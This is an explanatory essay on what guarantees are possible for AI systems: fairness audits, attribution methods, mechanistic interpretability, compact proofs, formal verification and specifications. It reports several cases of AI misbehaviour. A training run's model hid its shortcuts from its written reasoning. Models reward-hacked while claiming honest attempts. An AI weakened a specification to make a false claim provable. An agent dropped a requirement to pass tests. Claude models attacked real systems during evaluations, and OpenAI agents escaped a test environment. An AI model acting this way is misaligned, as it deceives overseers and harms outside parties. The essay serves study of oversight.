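*LLMs on Trial* (2025) asks models to act as judges and changes details of a case that should make no difference, as in the emergency triage test described earlier. Each version of the facts gets a separate query. The paper also shows why auditors must look at the direction of errors. If the real sentence is 150 months for everyone and a model gives men 100 and women 200, the average error is 50 months for both sexes, even though the model is clearly biased against women. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an audit that rewrote standard English questions in African American Vernacular English and found dialect bias in several leading models. Another audit found that models with explicit reasoning were more vulnerable to bias, so better reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model fairer.

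An audit can also go out of date when base rates change. If the assistant's error rates for patients who don't need an interpreter stay at 5% and 20% but their base rate falls from 20% to 10%, the predictive value of its flags drops from 80% to 64%. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* found that changes in base rates widened the gaps for high-risk groups when a model for predicting prolonged opioid use was applied to new data. Retraining improved overall performance but did not remove these gaps.

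### Two readings of the conflict theorems

On one reading, the theorems clarified a choice people have to make. ProPublica and the maker of COMPAS could have argued about their figures for years without noticing that their criteria were incompatible. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately avoid recommending one, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The hospital's managers might decide that missing an urgent patient is far worse than giving an unnecessary early appointment. They would then insist on equal false negative rates and accept unequal false positive rates, and they could explain this choice to patients.

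The other reading is that formal criteria draw attention away from the institutions around the model. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst and colleagues argue that computer scientists often define the system too narrowly, as just the data and the algorithm. Fairness also depends on what people do with a prediction, whether they can contest it, and how they change their behaviour in response. A definition that suits one setting may mislead in another, and sometimes the best remedy is not technical. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) likewise separates learning a fair model from making just decisions. The hospital's ranking could satisfy every criterion while patients miss their early appointments because the letters are in a language they can't read.

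This criticism is right about where to find many of the remedies, but the hospital still needs measurements to find the problem. Comparing base rates by group shows that patients who need an interpreter arrive sicker. Chouldechova's identity takes those base rates as given, but the hospital can change them. If family doctors had interpreters and these patients came earlier, so that 25% of them were urgent instead of 50%, the false positive rate for this group would fall from 20% to 6.7% at the same predictive value and false negative rate. The gap between the groups would shrink from 15 percentage points to less than 2.

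## Can explanations of a model carry guarantees?

A patient who needs an interpreter gets a late appointment and asks why. The hospital prints a list of the facts that most influenced her score. If the list is wrong, she may contest the wrong fact, and the hospital may look for unfairness in the wrong place. Kutyniok points out that an explanation offered to meet a legal duty must be reliable, and that people often ignore this. An attribution method, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output, produces a list whether or not the list is correct. Kutyniok therefore prefers methods with a theoretical basis, such as Shapley values or approaches from information theory.

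### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the gains of a joint project among its members. For a model, the members are the $n$ inputs. Let $v(S)$ be the average output when the inputs in a set $S$ keep this patient's values and the rest take values from other patients. If $N$ is the set of all inputs, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big).$$

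In other words, if someone reveals the patient's values one at a time in random order, $\phi_i$ is the average change in the output when value $i$ appears.

Suppose the urgency score depends on a kidney value and a potassium value. The average score is 2 with neither value known, 4 with only the kidney value, 3 with only the potassium value, and 9 with both. Then

$$\phi_{\text{kidney}}=\tfrac12\big[(4-2)+(9-3)\big]=4,\qquad \phi_{\text{potassium}}=\tfrac12\big[(3-2)+(9-4)\big]=3.$$

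Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the whole difference from the average, here $4+3=9-2$.
- Symmetry: two inputs that have the same effect in every combination get the same value.
- Null input: an input that never changes the output gets zero.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two scores, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs.

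These axioms guarantee a fair division of credit, but the result may not answer the patient's question. On its own, the kidney value adds 2 points and the potassium value adds 1. Their combination adds another 4, which the formula splits equally, so the kidney value gets 4 points of credit and the potassium value gets 3. These totals don't show how many points came from the combination.

The result also depends on how $v$ fills in the missing inputs. Suppose a record contains creatinine, a blood value, and a kidney filtration rate that the laboratory calculated from it. The network uses only creatinine, which raises the score by 4. If $v$ draws missing values independently of the known ones, creatinine gets 4 and the filtration rate gets 0, but the calculation runs the network on impossible records whose two values don't match. If $v$ draws only from patients who match the known values, each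 input gets 2, even though the network doesn't use the filtration rate.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no method can rank such overlapping inputs in a way that is faithful, stable and complete. A ranking is faithful if it matches the network, stable if it stays the same for equally good networks, and complete if it orders every pair of inputs. Two equally accurate networks may differ in which of the two kidney values they rely on more. A stable and complete ranking must put the same value first for both networks, so it is unfaithful to one of them. The core proof takes four lines and has been checked by computer in Lean. The hospital can avoid the problem by giving up completeness and reporting both values together as "kidney function".

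### The smallest part that fixes the output

Kutyniok's group starts from a different question, which is how little of an input is enough to keep the output nearly unchanged. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) turns this into an optimisation problem. A mask $s$ contains a 1 for every input to keep and a 0 for every input to replace with a random value $u_i$. For a network $f$ and a patient $x$, the task is

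$$\min_{s\in\{0,1\}^n}\;\mathbb E_{u}\Big[\text{dist}\big(f(x),\,f(s\odot x+(1-s)\odot u)\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i s_i\le \ell,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, "dist" measures how far the output has moved, and $\ell$ is the number of inputs the explanation may contain. The name comes from the theory of lossy compression, which studies how much data one must keep (the rate) for a given error (the distortion).

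Suppose a network flags patients who have poor kidney values and either high potassium or an age over 80. One patient meets all three conditions. We keep some of this patient's values and replace the rest at random, so that each replaced value meets its condition half the time, independently of the others. If we keep only the kidney value, the network still flags the patient in 75% of cases. If we keep only potassium and age, it does so in 50%. If we keep the kidney value and potassium, it always does, so those two values are a sufficient explanation. The kidney value and age are also sufficient, so the smallest explanation need not be unique.

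*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) extends the method to images, audio and simulations of cities. A variant for images, CartoonX, looks for the relevant large shapes and edges instead of single pixels. Kutyniok uses it to show what a network relied on when it misclassified a picture.

This kind of explanation is easy to test. The hospital can keep the two facts, randomise the rest of the record 3,000 times and count how often the flag changes. If the flag never changes, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it would change in fewer than 0.1% of such records. The guarantee covers only the chosen distribution of random values, which may again include impossible patients.

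Finding the smallest sufficient set is much harder than testing a given one. Stephan Wäldchen and colleagues proved this for yes-or-no inputs in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (2021). Deciding whether some set of at most $k$ inputs fixes the output with a required probability is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, and probably harder, because even checking one set exactly may require counting enormously many cases. Unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of $n^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest size, for any $\alpha>0$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs and $\alpha=0.1$, that factor is about 500. Practical programs therefore allow mask values between 0 and 1 and search by gradient descent, which may find an explanation that passes the test but is longer than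 necessary. As with verification, the theorem concerns the worst case, and a particular network may be easier.

### When an attribution is no better than a guess

Patients often want to know what would have changed the decision. Bilodeau and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that many attribution methods give no information about this. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including Shapley values. Complete here means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. Linear means that the scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the models' scores. For any attribution that an input might receive, and any way the output might respond to small changes in that input, some model has both that attribution and that response.

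Suppose two networks take only the kidney value as input, and both have an average score of 4 and give this patient a 6. A complete method must attribute +2 to the kidney value in both. But if the kidney value gets slightly worse, the score could rise in one network and fall in the other. Someone who knows only the attribution can only guess which would happen.

The theorem requires a class of models rich enough to contain both networks, and large neural networks are such a class. It doesn't show that training often produces the strange one. In medicine, a score usually rises with the severity of illness, so the guess would often be right, but the evidence for it would come from medical knowledge, not from the attribution. The hospital would do much better to change the kidney value in a copy of the record, run the network again and compare the scores, which answers the patient's question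 exactly for that change.

### Several explanations for one network

Attribution methods relate a model's outputs to its inputs, while mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the model's behaviour by the computations inside its network. Researchers typically look for a circuit, a part of the network that produces the behaviour by itself, and then for an algorithm that the circuit carries out.

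In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network's behaviour has a unique explanation. They trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping them small enough to list every candidate explanation, and found several in all cases. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, one circuit had several interpretations, and several algorithms passed the standard tests. In these tests, researchers change values inside the network and check whether the output responds as the algorithm predicts.

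A network with two hidden neurons shows how this can happen. A laboratory repeats a sample if exactly one of two tests, $a$ and $b$, is positive (1 rather than 0). The network computes

$$h_1=\rho(a+b),\qquad h_2=\rho(a+b-1),\qquad z=h_1-2h_2,$$

and answers "repeat" if $z$ is above 0.5. On a logical reading, $h_1$ represents "at least one positive", $h_2$ represents "both positive", and the answer is "at least one but not both". On an arithmetic reading, $h_1$ counts the positives, $h_2$ is the carry in a binary addition, and $z$ is the last digit of the sum. If an experimenter sets $h_1$ to 0, 1 or 2 and $h_2$ to 0 or 1 by hand, both readings predict the right answer in all six combinations.

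Nobody knows whether networks this small have more or fewer competing explanations than large ones trained on richer tasks, because nobody can list the candidates for a language model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that how well an explanation fits a model is still well defined. Two explanations can both fit, but a well-defined fit is enough for a guarantee, because a proof needs only one accurate explanation.

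### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned explanations into proofs. They trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer and one attention head, the component that decides how much weight each number gets. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the $64^4\approx16.8$ million possible inputs.

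The researchers then worked out the algorithm. The attention head gives larger numbers exponentially more weight and copies the numbers it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4, so a number 5 larger than another gets nearly 500 times the weight. The order of the four numbers hardly matters. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only about one input in 7,000 consists entirely of numbers that small.

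To prove a lower limit on accuracy, a computer can run a model on every input, but this is feasible only for tiny models. The explanation allows shortcuts. Take a wrong answer and ask whether it beats the right one. If we ignore the order of the numbers, the wrong answer wins only if a sum with one term for each number in the input is positive. Now keep the largest number and the last number fixed, and let the other two be $s$ and $t$. The sum for such an input has the form

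$$c+u(s)+u(t)=\tfrac12\big[c+2u(s)\big]+\tfrac12\big[c+2u(t)\big],$$

which is the average of the sums for two inputs that contain $s$ twice or $t$ twice. If the model gets both of those right, it must also get the mixed input right. The computer therefore has to check only inputs with at most three different numbers, plus a margin for the small effect of order.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 such strategies, which differ in how much of the explanation they use. These are some of the results:

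| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also handle all sufficiently small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also replace two parts of the model with simpler approximations | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same approximations, with a standard bound on the leftover error | 4 million | 0.0003% |

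The 95.3% proof takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and the limit it gives is less than five percentage points lower. Shorter proofs give much lower limits because they assume that whatever the explanation leaves out always does the greatest possible damage. This makes the proof a test of the explanation. Among proofs of similar length, the limit was higher for models whose attention more closely followed the simple "larger numbers get more weight" pattern. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple.

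Each proof covers a model's whole range of inputs, unlike a robustness certificate. But larger models pose a problem that Gross and colleagues could not solve. The matrix that controls attention is a product of several smaller matrices. When the team approximated each factor separately, every error was small, but their worst possible combination was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, so the proof guaranteed nothing.

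More layers make this worse. Suppose every layer multiplies a list of numbers by a large random matrix, scaled so that a typical error keeps its size. Such a matrix can still double an error that points in the worst direction. After 30 layers, a typical error is still the same size, but a layer-by-layer proof has to allow for growth by a factor of $2^{30}$, about a billion. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel out in practice. Their models also lack the ordinary layers of neurons in language models, and the proofs revealed nothing new about how the models work.

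### Estimating behaviour from the weights

Researchers can estimate how a model typically behaves instead of proving what it does in the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that also funded the work on compact proofs, takes this approach. It wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output that is too rare to appear in any test.

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and the structure of the network shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$. Measuring it directly would take about $10^{18}$ runs, but measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million. The hospital's safety case also multiplied probabilities, but it had to assume independence, whereas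 ARC hopes to derive it from the weights.

ARC conjectures that for every type of network there is an algorithm which, given the weights and a short explanation of their structure, estimates the average output at least as well as random sampling does in the same computing time. It calls this the "matching sampling principle". The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined but which roughly means that it may not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose the known structure suggests an average output of 0, but 100 tested inputs all give 1. Random sampling would estimate 1. A mechanistic algorithm would raise its estimate only by the tiny fraction of all inputs that it tested, until someone supplied a reason for the pattern.

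These explanations are for computers and may be as long and unreadable as the list of weights, so they would not help the patient who asks about her appointment.

The main result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP is a plain layered network. For a single neuron whose input $t$ follows a standard normal distribution, the average of $\rho(t)=\max\{0,t\}$ is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.399$. Estimating this by sampling with a standard error of 0.001 would take about 340,000 draws. For a whole network, the algorithm starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the approximate averages of the neurons, how the neurons vary together, and further corrections for how their distribution departs from a normal one.

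For networks with random weights, $n$ neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, the method takes time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a small error $\varepsilon$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling. The theorem covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did. It did even better on rare outputs, sometimes coming within 30% of the true probability of events 100 times rarer than sampling could detect with similar computation, according to Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. Despite needing less arithmetic, it often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised the program yet.

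A network with random weights is untrained, so it can't do anything useful. Training creates specific patterns that the algorithm does not track. ARC expects trained networks to be much more difficult, and plans to record new structure as it forms during training. The theorem also limits the average error over all random networks, so it gives no guarantee for a particular one. Even a successful programme might therefore produce good estimates rather than proofs.

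Critics accept the mathematics but doubt the link to safety. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, argues in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that some of what a network learns has no explanation inside it. *ARC's research agenda*, a review by a mathematician moving into AI safety, gives the example that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". The review adds that a model could behave well except when it sees the solution to a mathematical problem that nobody can yet solve. Until someone solves the problem, the estimated probability of harm would correctly be practically zero. The review also notes that better estimates could speed up ordinary training and so make AI more capable.

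Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, estimates in *Returning to ARC* that the organisation has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He thinks explanations of network behaviour very likely exist, but gives less than a 50% chance that finding them is practical. He still considers the work the best single backup plan if current safety methods stop working, and thinks that if the work fails, ARC may well know within a year.

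### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the hospital could show this text to the patient. The text can affect the answer because the model uses it as input, as when DeepSeek-R1 spells out a word to count its letters. But training mostly rewards the final answer, and nothing forces the text to include everything that influenced that answer.

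A training run that Google reported in October 2026 shows how a model's written reasoning can become a less reliable guide to what it does. Training put direct pressure on that reasoning, so what the model wrote there affected how its weights changed. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the terms the model used, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts taken without mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

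If the 26% applies to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. An observer who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the model was improving. This was one small run and not part of any production model, but the pressure on the reasoning is the likely cause, because in a comparable run without it, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before.

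Avoiding such pressure may not be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments with a common training penalty that keeps a model's text statistically close to an earlier version's. The penalty was not aimed at admissions of cheating, yet the models learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the task.

The hospital can measure this problem for influences it suspects. It could run 300 patient records through the model with and without a line stating that the patient knows the head of department. If the line changes the urgency score in 40 cases and the written reasoning mentions it in 30 of those, the reasoning omitted the influence in a quarter of the cases it affected. The result applies only to this line and this version of the model.

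The hospital could also build the explanation into the ranking system. The language model would only extract facts from the record, such as the kidney value and the date of the last visit, and a published table of points would convert them into a score. The patient could then see the whole calculation and check every fact in it, though a simple table may rank patients less accurately than a network.

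## Can the wanted behaviour be written down, and do a proof's assumptions hold in use?

The hospital could prove that its software applies the published table of points correctly to every record. Patients could still get the wrong appointments, because the proof does not show that the table itself is right. Every guarantee depends on its specification and assumptions, so a valid proof can fail to protect patients in three ways. The specification may differ from what the hospital wants. The mathematical model behind the proof may differ from the real ward. The proof may also cover one component while the failure happens in another, or where two components meet.

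### From intention to specification

The rule "no message leaves the hospital without approval" has an exact definition. Let $\text{Sent}(m,t)$ mean that message $m$ leaves at time $t$, and $\text{Approved}(m,s)$ that an authorised person approved exactly that text and recipient at time $s$. The rule is

$$\forall m\,\forall t\;\big(\text{Sent}(m,t)\;\Rightarrow\;\exists s<t\;\,\text{Approved}(m,s)\big).$$

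A short program can enforce this formula by keeping a list of approved messages and releasing nothing else. But if $m$ stood for a message's number instead of its content, the assistant could change the text after a nurse had approved it. Even when $m$ stands for the content, the formula lets the assistant send the same message any number of times after one approval.

"No harm to patients" has no agreed formal definition. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that such a specification needs definitions of harm and causation, neither of which is easy to formalise in general, although theoretical proposals exist. One possible definition is that an assistant harms a patient if it leaves them worse off than if it had done nothing. Chemotherapy then counts as harm in the first week and perhaps as a benefit a year later, so the definition needs a time limit. Giving one patient an early appointment delays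 another, so almost any ranking of patients harms somebody. An assistant that never answers does no harm under this definition, even if a patient dies waiting. Dalrymple and colleagues add that people can sometimes define harm for a particular context, as the hospital did when it set a maximum drug level in the blood.

### What "formally verified" means

The programmer Alperen Keles argued for caution in November 2026, soon after the proofs about 123 libraries. Keles is optimistic about formal verification but wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties of which program have been proved. As with the Signal proofs, people have to trust the definitions and the model of the machine, and they also have to trust the proof checker. A mistake in any of these can invalidate a claim about all inputs. A bug report is easier to trust because anyone can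 run the program on the reported input and see it fail.

Proof checkers contain mistakes. Kang and Kim report that one update to Lean fixed three errors that OpenAI had found, and that an AI agent had used one of them to "prove" a contradiction in two different ways. Running the same proof through a second, independently written checker reduces this risk.

Keles also argues that close scrutiny of specifications no longer works as a safeguard. When verification took years, experts examined each project's specification closely and other people built on the result, though bugs still turned up. By Keles's rough guess, AI has multiplied the amount of verified software a thousandfold, far more than experts can examine in that way. In an earlier post, Keles observed that most programs have no clear specification, and that often the program itself is the only full description of what it should do.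 The layers closest to the user are the hardest to specify. The hospital's database should return exactly what a doctor entered, which is easy to define, but nobody has a formula for a dose warning that a tired nurse will notice.

Experts get specifications wrong too. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports a wrong rounding constant in the mathematical specification of one step in libcrux, a verified cryptographic library, so code proved to match that specification would be wrong. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with the library's developer, Cryspen. Writing for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) agreed on the need to be precise about what a proof covers and announced clearer documentation.

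### When an AI writes the specification

An AI that writes both the specification and the proof can make its task easier by choosing a weak specification. Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which an AI had to formalise the deliberately false claim that if $3^x=5$, then $3^{x+2}=51$ (the correct value is $9\times5=45$). The AI defined $x$ as a whole number. No whole number satisfies $3^x=5$, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

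Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, tested how much a verifier's acceptance shows about a program. They rebuilt an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7. On one set of simple programming tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs included a requirement that their results match a separate specification. The researchers caution that a program can include a meaningful requirement without referring to a specification. But 94.7% included no requirement on their results at all, so the verifier could establish little more than that they were well formed and would finish. The researchers' own system ties every program to a specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another.

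Better models still often write specifications that don't match the requirements. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that only a third to a half of the AI-written specifications with valid syntax were correct. GPT-5.5 wrote many more specifications with valid syntax than the other models tested, but its overall share of correct ones was only slightly higher. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), where AI had to fix real software problems and prove the fixes correct, the judges unanimously rejected 81 of 500 attempts solely because the specification did not capture what the task required.

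Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) prove in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, so no algorithm can always translate prose faithfully into a formal language. Like Rice's theorem, this rules out a method that works in every case, but people can still check a particular translation. They also show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof. Lean's check still establishes the formal theorem, but it does not show that the written argument is correct.

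### Testing a specification

Kleppmann calls the loss of meaning in AI translation "a manageable risk", and one way to manage it is to test the specification itself. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, start from the request to sort a list. Suppose the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. Their tool catches such mistakes in two steps:

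1. One AI model translates the specification into plain English without seeing the original request, so it cannot read the request's meaning into the formula.
2. Another model compares this translation with the request and reports any difference.

They tested the tool on 362 Dafny specifications, about half of them deliberately wrong. The verifier had accepted every wrong one. The tool flagged 94.5% of the wrong specifications and 8.3% of the right ones. If half of 1,000 AI-written specifications were wrong, the tool would pass about 28 wrong ones and 459 right ones, so about 6% of those that passed would be wrong. Real mistakes may be harder to spot than deliberate ones. The separate translation helped weak judges most, and the strongest model tested did about as well without it.

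The hospital can also test a specification on examples. A pharmacist writes down 50 orders that it should reject and 50 that it should allow, and a program reports any order where the specification disagrees with the pharmacist. This would have caught the missing minimum in the hospital's dose check.

Ordinary testing depends on complete requirements as much as proof does. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes an AI agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data, which left it useless but still able to pass every test.

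Incomplete specifications can still be useful. The proofs about Anthropic's 123 libraries rule out a class of attacks on the hospital's gate, even though they do not show that most of those libraries work as intended. A commenter on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* gives another narrow example, a proof that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that AI-written conditions on a program's output caught one in eight real bugs in a collection from large Java projects, which is a good result for an inexpensive additional check, though a poor one for a guarantee.

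### The model and the real ward

The dose check allowed up to 15 mg per hour on the assumption that the patient's body clears the drug from between 1.5 and 3 litres of blood per hour. If the patient's kidneys get worse overnight and clearance falls to 0.5 litres per hour, a dose of 15 mg per hour raises the drug level towards $15/0.5=30$ mg per litre, three times the limit. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about clearance has become false.

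Kang and Kim point out that no proof inside the model can establish that the model fits the world, because somebody has to compare the two from outside. The hospital can do this by measuring kidney function every morning and stopping the drug if the value is outside the range. The check may come hours late, and it works only for assumptions that somebody thought to measure.

Models of software can be wrong too. Tolmach and Klaus describe how researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a program that keeps data consistent across several computers. Claude produced essentially the textbook version of the method Etcd uses, which passed every formal check but had little to do with the actual code. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the code. An easy safeguard is to compare the formal model with the real program on random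 inputs, as the team behind the verified Python interpreter did.

### Tests that reached real systems

A false assumption about isolation caused real damage in 2026. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that everything was a simulation without internet access. But the models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests.

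Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In one, a model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the third, a research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. A further search in August found a fourth incident, from January.

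Anthropic first judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, after a fuller analysis, it revised this judgement, finding that the models had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. When researchers replayed part of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. But Anthropic also believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

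These incidents support the critics of proof. Suppose someone had proved in advance that the tests could not affect any outside system. The theorem would have had the form

$$\text{the test machines are isolated}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{no outside system is affected}.$$

The machines were not isolated, so the theorem would have been true but would not have protected anyone. Kang and Kim make the same argument about OpenAI's agents, which escaped from a test environment in July. The testers had assumed that the package service would only fetch software, but the agents could make it send other requests. A proof based on that assumption would have been valid but would not have prevented the escape.

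Supporters of proof can reply that isolation depends on ordinary software and network settings, so it can be verified without understanding a neural network. Forty test machines have at most $40\times39=1{,}560$ one-way connections among themselves and 40 to the outside. A simple program can follow every permitted connection and determine whether any route leads out. Kang and Kim agree that this check is possible when people can list all the routes, and say the remaining risk is that the list doesn't match the real network. A test machine could also try to contact an outside address before each run and cancel the run if it gets an answer. Anthropic acknowledges in its July report that carefully checking all the routes to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

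The reply is convincing for Anthropic's incidents, where the route was open by mistake. OpenAI's case was harder because the package service was supposed to be reachable, so somebody would have had to prove what that service could and could not do. Such proofs about ordinary software became much easier to produce in 2026.

Isolation doesn't help when a system needs outside access to do its work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it access. A hospital assistant that writes to family doctors also needs outside access. The hospital can require approval for every message, but the hospital also depends on how the model behaves. In Anthropic's simulated replication of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took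 a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

### From components to a system

Failures often occur outside the verified part of a system. *Verification Theatre*, which Kobeissi (2026) wrote for Symbolic Software, lists thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine of them in code that the proofs did not cover. One caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

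Two verified components can also fail together, even if each meets its own specification. Suppose that one program provably copies the kidney clearance from the laboratory report, and another provably calculates the maximum dose from it. The report gives the clearance as 25 millilitres per minute, which equals 1.5 litres per hour. The dose program takes clearance in litres per hour, so it treats the value as 25 litres per hour and allows 250 mg per hour instead of 15. The drug level would rise towards $250/1.5\approx167$ mg per litre.

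Proofs combine safely if each component guarantees exactly what the next one assumes. If $A$ guarantees $Q$ whenever $P$ holds, and $B$ guarantees $R$ whenever $Q$ holds, then $A$ followed by $B$ guarantees $R$ whenever $P$ holds. This works for any number of components without weakening the guarantee. In the example, $Q$ should have included the unit.

Measured reliabilities do not combine so well. If the assistant handles a referral in 20 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, it completes a referral with probability

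$$0.99^{20}\approx 82\%.$$

To complete 99% of referrals, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time.

If failures are not independent, multiplying the steps' success rates gives the wrong answer. When no two steps ever fail on the same referral, the failure rates add up to 20% and 80% of referrals succeed. When all 20 steps fail on the same difficult referrals, 99% succeed. Correlated failures can therefore make a chain of steps more reliable, although they make backups such as an aircraft's second control system less effective.

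Even the range from 80% to 99% assumes that somebody measured each step on the inputs it receives in the chain. If testers gave the dosing step only correct summaries but the real chain sometimes gives it faulty ones, its 99% figure no longer applies.

### Impossibility results as design rules

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, proposes turning impossibility theorems into instructions for engineers. A theorem qualifies if engineers can calculate in advance where the limit lies, if it shows what is lost by exceeding that limit, and if it leads to a rule for what to do instead. Guo's main example is a limit on how many reasoning steps a transformer can do reliably without outside tools. For twelve model designs, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, the estimated limits ranged from 19 to 31 steps. Under an assumption about the type of task,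 further training cannot remove the limit, so the rule is to hand problems that need more steps to a conventional program.

The thesis applies its rules to an assistant that answers questions about financial regulation in 12 steps, with an error rate of 3% per step. Twelve steps are within the limit, but the chance of at least one error is $1-0.97^{12}\approx31\%$, which is too high for legal work. Guo therefore adds redundant checks. The calculated result matches a majority vote among three attempts at each step, which fails only if at least two attempts are wrong:

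$$12\times3\times0.03^2\approx3.2\%.$$

The measured error rate was 4.7%, almost 50% higher than the guaranteed 3.2%. The guarantee assumed that attempts fail independently, and Guo attributes the higher rate to attempts that go wrong together. The rule was still worth following, since 4.7% is far better than 31%. The test used a benchmark because nobody had deployed the assistant with regulated users.

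Guo's approach works well when a theorem yields a number. Chouldechova's identity does, because it lets the hospital calculate the false positive rates that its other choices imply. The approach works less well for Rice's theorem, which does not identify the programs on which a given checker will fail. Guo's formula for the reasoning limit contains a constant fitted to measurements of the twelve designs, so an engineer with a newer model should measure that model's limit.

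The thesis lists sixteen such rules in four areas: reasoning, further training, the use of outside knowledge, and trust between agents. It proves guarantees for only two combinations of them. One combines bidding rules that encourage honesty with cryptographic checks on the work, in a market where AI agents bid for tasks. The bound on the expected loss is proportional to the sum of the cryptographic error probability, which is practically zero, and the probability that an agent bids dishonestly, which can be as high as 16% for GPT-4. The combined guarantee is therefore only about as good as its weaker part. Guo warns that the theorem does not certify a deployed system as trustworthy from end to end.

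Guo proves one of the six pairings between different areas, reports obstacles to another and leaves four open. The hospital's assistant would need guarantees from all four areas at once, because it reasons about doses, learns from the hospital's notes, looks up records and exchanges data with other software. Guo calls a theorem combining all four guarantees the central open problem of the thesis.
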